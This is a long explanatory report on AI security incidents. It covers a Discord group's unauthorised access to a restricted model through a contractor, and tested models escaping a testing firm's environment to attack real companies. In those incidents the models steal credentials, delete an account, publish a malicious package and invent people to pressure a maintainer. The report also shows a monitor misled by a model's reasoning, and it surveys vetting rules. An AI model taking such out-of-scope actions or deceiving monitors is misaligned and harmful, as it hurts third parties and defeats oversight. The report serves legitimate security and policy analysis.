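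Mercor could have avoided the malicious versions by pinning LiteLLM. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have worked, because the versions were available for less than an hour. Waiting works partly because other people install new releases sooner, and someone has to install or inspect a bad package before the problem is discovered. But security firms scan new packages, so a company that waits isn't relying only on others being compromised first.

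Credentials that each opened only one system, or that expired within an hour, would have been much less useful to the thieves, even after a malicious download. If the samples are genuine, the thieves reached Mercor's chat and ticketing systems. If the gang's larger claim is true, they also reached source code and databases.

### From Mercor to a guessed address

The evidence is weakest for this part of the chain. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included information about the secret projects of Mercor's customers. Only Bloomberg's source says that the Discord group used some of this information to find Mythos Preview, and neither Mercor nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed this claim.

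The group may not have needed Mercor's data. Its bots were already collecting details that AI companies had left in public, and the contractor had used Anthropic's models for work and had presumably seen how the company names them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic had also exposed details of Mythos before the launch by leaving them in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune was first to report on the model.

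Bloomberg's account does not place the group inside Mercor's systems. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates Mercor's role in writing that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor", and Breached.company overstates it further by saying the group entered "Through Mercor's Backdoor". Bloomberg also names Mercor but withholds the name of the vendor whose permission the contractor used, which suggests that they are different companies.

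Mercor could have deleted its customers' technical details when each project ended, or stored them separately. Anthropic had about six days to change its naming scheme between Mercor's confirmation and the launch. Neither step would have helped much by itself. Everyone who uses an online service can see its address, so an address with thousands of legitimate users will not stay secret for long. The ordinary control is an authorisation check, where the server confirms on every request that the account may use the model. An account without permission then gets an error message even if its user has guessed the address correctly.

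### The contractor's own permission

A guessed address would presumably have been useless without the contractor's permission. Bloomberg's account does not specify whether that permission was supposed to cover Mythos Preview, and the right control depends on the answer.

If the contractor's approval covered only the models they had worked on, then the system let an account open a model that nobody had approved it for. In that case, a separate list of approved accounts for Mythos Preview would have stopped the whole group, including the contractor. A commenter on Slashdot suspected something similar, that Anthropic had put the new model behind a general permission for preview models and hoped nobody would go looking. That is a guess, but it fits the story that the group had to work out where the model was, since approved testers would normally get the address from Anthropic or their employer.

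If the vendor was testing Mythos Preview and the contractor had approval, the list would have let the contractor in. The failure would then be in how the other members got access, which is not public either. If the contractor gave them a password, requiring a hardware key or a vendor-managed computer to log in would have made sharing access much harder. But the contractor could also have typed in requests for the others, which no login control prevents. The vendor would then have had to rely on its contract with the contractor, supervision and reviews of the account's activity.

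The contractor's job status is also uncertain. The Next Web says the person currently works at the contracting firm. Bloomberg's source had "performed contract work" for a company, which could mean a freelancer whose project was already over, and Breached.company says the contractor's credentials "still functioned". If the work had ended, the vendor could have prevented the unauthorised access by closing the account on the last day. If the person was a freelancer, Anthropic would have considered them a fourth party and might never have seen their name.

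The group did not need to steal a login in either case. But PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* attributes the access to "compromised contractor credentials", and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the users exploited shared accounts and API keys at vendors that do penetration testing. Neither claim appears in the passages of Bloomberg's article that other outlets quote. According to the source, the contractor used permission that a company had granted. A firm that read only the mistaken versions might change every password and be no better protected against an employee who gives friends access.

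### Two weeks of use

The group reportedly used the model regularly from 7 to 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned of the access from Bloomberg.

Asking for simple websites was a sensible way to avoid detection, because a filter that looks for attempts to write exploits would not normally flag a request to build a web page. The user's identity was a better clue than the content of the prompts. In its first days, Mythos Preview had a short list of approved organisations, so Anthropic or the vendor could have compared the accounts that used the model each day with the accounts that were allowed to. This would have caught an unapproved contractor on the first day, whatever the prompts were about. It would have been less effective against an approved contractor, whose account would have been on the list. The signs would then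 have been fainter, such as logins from unfamiliar computers or at odd hours, or a security tester's account that was never used for testing.

### What an outside researcher could have reported

Software companies often learn about security flaws from outsiders, and many publish rules for reporting them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. It aims to acknowledge each report within three business days.

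The policy applies to internet-facing systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls. It excludes systems that third parties, including service providers and contractors, own, operate or control, even those under an Anthropic web address. Researchers are supposed to follow the third party's disclosure process instead. Subject to Anthropic's discretion, the policy also excludes compromises involving an insider, account takeovers and dependency hijacking, in which an attacker slips malicious code into a library that other software relies on.

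Nearly every step in the April incident falls under one of these exclusions. Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor were other companies' systems, and the access to Mythos Preview came through a vendor's environment with an insider's help. A missing authorisation check on Anthropic's own servers would probably have counted as a misconfiguration and been in scope. But a researcher who found that guessing an address gave access to the model from inside a vendor's environment would have had trouble telling whose servers were at fault, and therefore whether Anthropic's promise applied. If the fault was the vendor's, the researcher would have had to hope the vendor had its own disclosure process.

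This is partly justified, because Anthropic has no right to invite strangers to probe other organisations' computers, and a vendor might hold other clients' data on the same machines. But Anthropic could still promise to act on reports about its vendors, and not to pursue people for making them, without authorising or encouraging anyone to test the vendors' systems. It could also require every vendor with access to a restricted model to publish a disclosure process.

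A broader policy would have done little for Bloomberg's source, because Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and two weeks of building websites goes well beyond that. It might have been more useful to anyone else in the Discord channel who had heard about the access, took no part in it and did not know whom to tell.

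## When an outside testing firm's environment fails

In April, people used a vendor's permission to reach a model they weren't approved to use. Testing firms pose a different risk because they run powerful models with the usual filters off. If someone has left the test computers connected to the internet, the model may attack organisations that have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, models from three labs did this from the systems of one testing firm, Irregular.

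### Why testers get a model without its filters

The capture-the-flag exercise is a common test of a model's hacking ability. The tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it.

The filters on a public model would end such an exercise almost at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running the filters from three public models over the records of several exercises. All of the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (about 5,000 words), probably because the instructions asked for a cyberattack. A test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, so the lab would learn little about what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing a login to the restricted version.

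With the filters off, only the model's trained caution and the isolation of the test computers protect outsiders. The exercises also work against that caution. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the exercises favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

An outside testing firm's environment can fail without anyone stealing or misusing a login, so vetting users and securing their accounts does not prevent such failures.

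### What happened in Irregular's environment

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ComplexDiscovery gives its reported valuation as $450 million in September 2025. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents across six of those runs. In each, Claude got into a real organisation's systems from or through Irregular's environment.

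Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. Neither has explained who misunderstood what. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and it now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. Perhaps the two companies had no shared record of whether these machines should be online, or had one but nobody checked the machines against it.

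The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Whom it attacked | Known harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | An unrelated third party | Took credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user records and deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
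| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Anyone who installed a malicious package it had published | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model (one run) | A company whose machine was near its assigned target on the network | Downloaded files and left a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

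The models mostly used basic techniques. Mythos 5 put in unusual effort, spending most of its run trying to get the accounts it needed to publish on PyPI. Its package was up for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that check new packages. If it had stayed up longer, ordinary programmers might have installed it too.

The September assessment also reported more harm from the Opus 4.7 incident. In July, Anthropic had reported that the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The assessment adds that the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. A day after publishing the assessment, Anthropic corrected two errors that had exaggerated the harm. It had overstated how long the package was on PyPI, giving the time as about 90 minutes, and had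 written that the research model got into several neighbouring systems when it got into only one.

### Months without anyone noticing

Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July, which dated from April, and about seven months to find the January incident. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

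PyPI stopped the malicious package quickly. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems, while the headline of a newspaper story by the journalist Hakan, which he links to in *Edition 14* (2026), credits a man from Vienna. Both could be right if the man's report prompted the removal, but neither account explains how Anthropic and Irregular missed the package.

The attacks were easy to miss partly because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and that its logs are full of suspicious activity because the models are supposed to be attacking something.

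That explains why transcripts are hard to read, but it is a weaker excuse for missing an open connection. In an environment that should have no internet access, even one connection to an outside address means something is wrong, and nobody has to judge whether it was part of a legitimate attack. Anthropic itself says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem.

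Anthropic's July review missed the January incident because the AI agents used to search for runs with internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

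Other labs had the same problem without knowing it. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents involving Anthropic's models on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies Meta as the third affected lab. Each lab had its own models' transcripts, but presumably only Irregular could compare all three sets.

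Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue from a single test scenario. That doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. Opus 4.7 picked its victim because of the matching name, but the other Claude models found theirs without one, and renaming the fictional company would not have closed the connection.

### Tests that failed for other reasons

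OpenAI's July incident had a different cause. Its models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which no check of the settings would have revealed, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. EDRM (2026) describes another cause in tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, where the list of permitted connections was too broad.

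The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the connection so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

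AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, through general monitoring not designed for these tests. It stopped every run within about an hour. AISI knew its test machines were online and was watching their traffic, but still took days to catch what Anthropic and Irregular had missed for months. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

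### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic says it also follows.

The test environment should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the interface the tester uses to send requests to the model. The tester should verify this before every evaluation. This addresses the failure at Irregular, where both companies relied on an assumption. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that it was a matter of "basic control measures". Testers should also keep API keys outside the environment, so that a model or an intruder inside it can't take them. If a test needs the internet, as AISI thought its tests did,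 Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

A sealed environment may still have an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. Testers should ask the model to look for a way out before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal only the flaws that the model finds and is willing to report.

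Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Two of the Claude incidents began that way, but a check beforehand would probably have missed both because the targets went offline after the exercises had started. Opus 4.6 knocked its own target offline by accident, and the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. A working way to quit would have been more useful. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command did nothing because of an error in Anthropic's own test software. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the target disappeared and told the model it could quit without penalty, it quit within four steps every time.

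Anthropic now wants every prompt to specify which systems, actions and networks are in and out of scope, which none of the prompts in the four Claude incidents did. It also wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If someone has misconfigured the network, an instruction still applies, but a claim about the environment may be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

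A written scope is probably the weakest of these measures. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. AISI's prompt named networks that were in and out of scope but didn't say how the models could use the internet.

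Finally, testers should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the exercise. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. This would address the months of delay, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the evidence the monitor uses. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Network traffic is useful evidence because it is harder for the model's reasoning to explain away.

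These practices cover testers. In August, Anthropic was still writing similar practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without the filters. A bank that runs Mythos 5 against its own network could have the same kind of accident if the network has a connection the bank has forgotten.

Stricter conditions could also reduce outside testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the September release was the first to bypass the institute. This may be unrelated to the incidents, but a lab that responds to containment failures by using fewer outside testers also loses a check on its own judgement.

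### Was the model also at fault?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when a model doesn't act as its makers intended. Anthropic argued that Claude had been misled into taking real systems for part of the exercise, because its instructions ruled out internet access. Irregular makes the related argument that the website with the matching name was so poorly protected that most leading models could break in easily, so the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's abilities or behaviour.

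By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

The evidence against Mythos 5 comes mainly from two experiments. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of it did, whereas the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps during the run. In the other, Anthropic replayed the moment when the model decided to publish the package, but with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It dropped its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.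 Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. In replays, a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access stopped it every time.

The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, which seemed reassuring in July but may have been mostly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later in other replays.

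Replays start the model with a long record of its own attack, which could push it to continue. Anthropic also built fresh simulations, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models were right to think that nothing in these simulations was real, so the figures are weaker evidence of what they would do to a real company. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by asking the model directly whether an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that it often attacked even in situations where it said an attack would do so, and that they found similar results in models from other companies.

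This is enough to reject the purely operational explanation. Irregular may be right that the incident doesn't single out one model, but that doesn't rule out a fault that many models share. Still, a sealed network would have prevented all four Claude incidents, and a vendor can make that fix itself, unlike retraining the model. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

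### Who is responsible to the victim

When a model attacks a company from a testing firm's machine, the company usually has no contract with the firm or the lab and may not know that either exists. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is liable in such a case.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Irregular as the deployer in the Mythos 5 incident and Anthropic as the developer. The two companies' roles were less distinct than those labels imply. Irregular built the environment and failed to notice that its fictional company shared a name with a real website. Anthropic wrote the prompt, turned off the filters, held the transcripts and supplied the test software whose quit command failed in January.

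Anthropic also chose, without Irregular's involvement, which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. One had been trained with early exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. Anthropic released the other, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

The strongest case for holding the lab responsible first is that it chose the vendor, decided to remove the safeguards and can afford to compensate a small company for a deleted account or a stolen database. A victim shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue about a network setting. But if the lab always bore the full cost, vendors would have less reason to check their networks, so the lab's contract should let it recover part of the cost from a careless vendor. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which covers repairs to its testing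 process but isn't an offer to pay for all the damage.

Models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the website with the matching name. Opus 4.7 found accounts there that other AI models had apparently left behind. Working out which lab's model did what would require combining transcripts that the labs normally keep from one another. Irregular says companies need to agree, before an incident happens, on rules for sharing such evidence.

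### METR's review

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first eight-week term, which could be extended, would have ended in early November. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates had no report on the incidents. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's own incident.

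METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. It did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the incident investigation has similar terms, the public may get METR's conclusions without being able to check them, and Irregular's other customers may not learn enough about the misunderstanding to avoid repeating it.

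## How labs vet organisations and limit what they pass on

A lab chooses its testing firms and can negotiate with each one. It knows much less about the banks, consultancies and lone researchers who apply to use a restricted model, and it has to judge most of them from a form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a trusted-access programme, in which the lab checks who an applicant is and then loosens the safeguards on that applicant's account. Anthropic has published the most detail about its programme.

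### Applying to Anthropic's programme

Anthropic revised its programme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now lists three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access), all of which include Claude Mythos 5.2. The tier determines how much cybersecurity work the filters let through. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Now an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply to use its successor, though only at the Defense tier.

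Applicants apply to Anthropic through an online portal. Anthropic approves each account separately, so a company with several Claude accounts has to apply for each one, and only an owner or administrator of the account can submit the form. That person needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

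The applicant then describes its security work. For Defense Access a description is enough, but Red Team applicants need evidence. An established testing firm can offer, for example, an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

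Most of this evidence shows that an applicant is skilled and known in the field, which is easier to establish than whether they are honest. A skilled criminal could earn a CVE credit, and that has probably become easier now that public models can find flaws in source code. On paper, a firm registered last month could meet the evidence requirement with a single credit, while a small firm without one would have to be at least a year old. However, Anthropic warns that meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee approval. An applicant with a public record also has a reputation to lose.

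Next, the applicant declares that it has each of the security controls on a list, and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews together with the US government. Under the earlier programme, one applicant described in AppSec Santa (2026) triggered Claude's filters in the morning and had approval that afternoon. Same-day approval leaves enough time to check a passport and a company register, but not to find out much about how a company manages its laptops.

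The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, such as having a main business outside defensive security. Anthropic also considers where the capability might end up, including whether someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over. For the same reason, it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

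Approval usually doesn't turn on the tier by itself. For customers who use Claude through the API, an administrator has to choose or create a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own users, and turn the tier on there. Anthropic doesn't allow this in the default workspace, which keeps the loosened safeguards away from a company's ordinary traffic. On Team plans, which serve smaller companies, Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, including any who do no security work.

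### What each tier allows and requires

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
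| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login | Multifactor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced every seven days; not allowed from 15 December 2026 | Turned off | Turned off |
| Devices | No listed rule | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | No listed rule | Required | Required |
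| Background checks | No listed rule | Required | Required |

Phishing-resistant authentication ties a login to a device or hardware key, so a stolen password or code isn't enough to get in. Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a company's computers can contact. They can stop malware from sending stolen credentials to a thief, or a model from going beyond its test and attacking third parties, as several did from Irregular's machines. Background checks would probably have helped less in the worst known case of this kind, since Peter Williams, who stole exploits from Trenchant, had worked for an intelligence agency.

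Anthropic's instructions on Red Team keys conflict. The application checklist calls for the organisation to replace its keys at least every seven days, but the set-up steps require it to turn API keys off. The set-up steps presumably take precedence, because a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

The Defense Access change on 15 December matters because a static API key works for anyone who has it until it expires or someone revokes it. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a seven-day cycle, the key has an average of three and a half days left. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was trying stolen logins within about four and a half hours. A key on a seven-day cycle would still have worked after that delay about 97% of the time.

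Workload identity federation removes the need for permanent keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program proves who it is with an identity it already has, such as one from the cloud service it runs on, and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. A thief who copies that credential has to use it before it expires, and can't find a permanent key in a file months later. Malicious code that stays on the machine could still request new credentials in the program's name.

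Anthropic's software enforces the caps on users for API customers. Every account administrator takes up a seat, which makes sense because administrators can give themselves access. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces return to stricter safeguards until it is back within the cap. This could tempt a team of 30 with 25 seats to share logins, although hardware keys make sharing inconvenient.

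Caps limit the risk at each organisation better than they limit the total risk. At the illustrative rate used earlier of one leak per 2,000 users per year, an organisation with 25 users has about a 1.2% chance of a leak in a year, and one with 75 has about a 3.7% chance. But Anthropic is moving the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing into the Specialized tier. If they all filled their 25 seats, there would be about 5,000 users and a 92% chance of at least one leak a year. Many organisations will use fewer seats, and the real leak rate is unknown.

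### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In May 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request for a working exploit. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live website. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also built the live attack.

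OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak. The ordinary level remains, the middle one is now Daybreak Blue, and Daybreak Red includes the specialised cyber models. The Red models now refuse much less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the hard requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with the 95.0% mentioned earlier for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model, requires separate approval on top of Red.

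OpenAI has also limited what Blue access unlocks on some newer general-purpose models. According to its current overview, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only organisations with Red approval get looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An employee with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if the employer's workspace has Red approval, so a Blue login from such a company may be more useful to a thief than one from a company without it.

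An organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, then contacts it to verify the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the remaining steps. OpenAI does its own checks and decides which tiers the organisation may use. Access is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on for chosen roles or API projects. Employees who sign in to OpenAI's coding tool through ChatGPT must also switch it on themselves. OpenAI suggests requesting the same React exploit to check that the access works.

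OpenAI checks more of the security itself for individuals, who can apply only for Blue. It requires a hardware key and an identity check, and disables login by password or text message. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant instead of adopting OpenAI's account-security settings. Organisations with Red access must now enforce single sign-on.

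Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still lets organisations use API keys with its most permissive models. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts requests by default only from approved network addresses. Someone who stole a key from an engineer's laptop couldn't use it from home, but could still use it from inside the company's network. OpenAI describes this default only for GPT-6 Cyber, but every Red organisation can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is permissive enough to be worth stealing access to.

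### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started with narrower access. In July 2026, it announced that governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, its tool for finding and patching flaws (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Fairwind Program followed in September with a newer model. Flynn says the program would first admit governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on.

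Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Anthropic instead has organisations run background checks on their own staff and confirm that they have done so. Google's partners have to use phishing-resistant login and track how employees use the model, and they can't share or resell access. Google doesn't appear to have published tiers or caps like Anthropic's, so outsiders can less easily tell what a particular partner can do.

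### What the labs check and what they take on trust

A lab may check whether an organisation meets a requirement, use software to block anyone who doesn't comply, or rely on the organisation's promise to comply.

| Programme | Checked by the lab or its vendor | Enforced by software | Promised by the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Identity, business registration, evidence for Red Team and Specialized | API key settings, user caps | Staff background checks, device control, outbound network controls, permission for each test |
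| OpenAI | Identity or business registration, suitability | Hardware keys for individuals, access off by default, approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Internal use only, permission to test each target |
| Google | Security history and ethical record | Not public | Phishing-resistant login, internal teams only, tracking of use |

Labs check the organisation much more thoroughly than the people inside it. Once Anthropic has approved a Red Team, an administrator can add users up to the cap without applying again. Anthropic says these users must belong to the team named in the application. But for a company's own red team, it asks only for the team's name, leader and approximate headcount, so it presumably couldn't tell whether an added user was a long-serving employee or a newly hired freelancer.

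Anthropic's rule is that an organisation that relies on outside testers for Red Team work should have the testing firm apply for access in its own name. The testing firm then becomes a third party that Anthropic has checked and can remove, rather than a fourth party. The rule works only if the organisation cooperates, because a bank in a hurry could give a contractor a company email address and laptop and add them as a user.

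The rule also might not have prevented the unauthorised access in April, because the contractor worked for a vendor that tested models for Anthropic, and such vendors probably use the models under separate contracts. Anthropic would need equivalent rules in those contracts. The vendor's staff could also be a greater risk because some of them see models before release.

The stricter requirements also don't apply to everyone yet. Anthropic said in October that existing members of Glasswing and of the earlier verification programme could keep using the models they already had under their old terms. They move to the new tiers for newer models, and Glasswing members don't need fresh approval for the current ones. This avoids interrupting critical defenders, but some of the organisations with the earliest and most powerful access may be held to the oldest security requirements.

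An attestation still has some value. If a company lies in one, the lab has grounds to remove it, and the company is probably more likely to lose a lawsuit. Attesting also forces someone at the company to ask whether the controls exist. But a manager can sincerely attest that the company controls its devices while a forgotten laptop remains uncontrolled. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identification and use-case requirements to prevent all misuse. A lab could improve on attestation with little extra work by asking a random sample of organisations for proof, such as an export of their device settings, and suspending those that can't provide it.

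The identity checks add another supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic also uses Persona, and that someone found about 2,500 accessible files of Persona data on a US government-authorised system. It is unclear how sensitive the files were. A break-in at Persona could reveal who has applied to two rival labs for access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, which would help someone planning to phish or bribe those applicants. It wouldn't by itself give anyone a login to either model.

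### Cloud hosts and third-party platforms

An approved organisation can use a model through a cloud provider instead of directly from its maker. To use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, an administrator links the company's cloud account to its Anthropic account and runs a command that proves control of it. The administrator then turns on the tier for that account. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval. Amazon's Bedrock service is open only to a few organisations because it doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires.

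Cloud access may weaken the separation between users. In October, approval on Claude Platform on AWS, one of the Amazon routes, applied to every workspace, with no step to assign it to a particular one. Who could use the loosened model then depended largely on how well the customer had set up its own permissions. Large companies often give many people broad rights in their cloud accounts, so an administrator would do better to link a separate account that only the security team can open.

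Third-party platforms put one more company between the lab and the user. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces instructions from June for the coding tool Cursor, under which a large customer could apply to Anthropic and then have a chosen group of employees use some Claude models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic allows Defense and Red Team Access through such platforms but excludes Specialized Access. The exclusion is sensible because a platform handles the user's login and requests, and a security failure there could expose both. But Red Team Access already includes exploit development, so an intruder who wanted exploits might not need Specialized Access.

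OpenAI also sells Daybreak through Bedrock, but still decides who gets access. It lists GPT-5.6-Cyber there for Red customers, not the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

### Using a restricted model for customers

The tiers described so far cover an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs additional approval from Anthropic for each service or product it sells.

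Anthropic accepts applications from firms that offer managed services, in which only the firm's own staff operate the model. The applicant explains who runs the model and what the client gets, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

Anthropic's rules for products depend on whether customers can direct the model. In early October, it was not yet reviewing constrained products, in which customers can't. It has since opened applications for these, but only if they are built on Defense Access and have data retention turned on. It doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model, because selling one would in effect give restricted access to people Anthropic hasn't vetted. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its own access.

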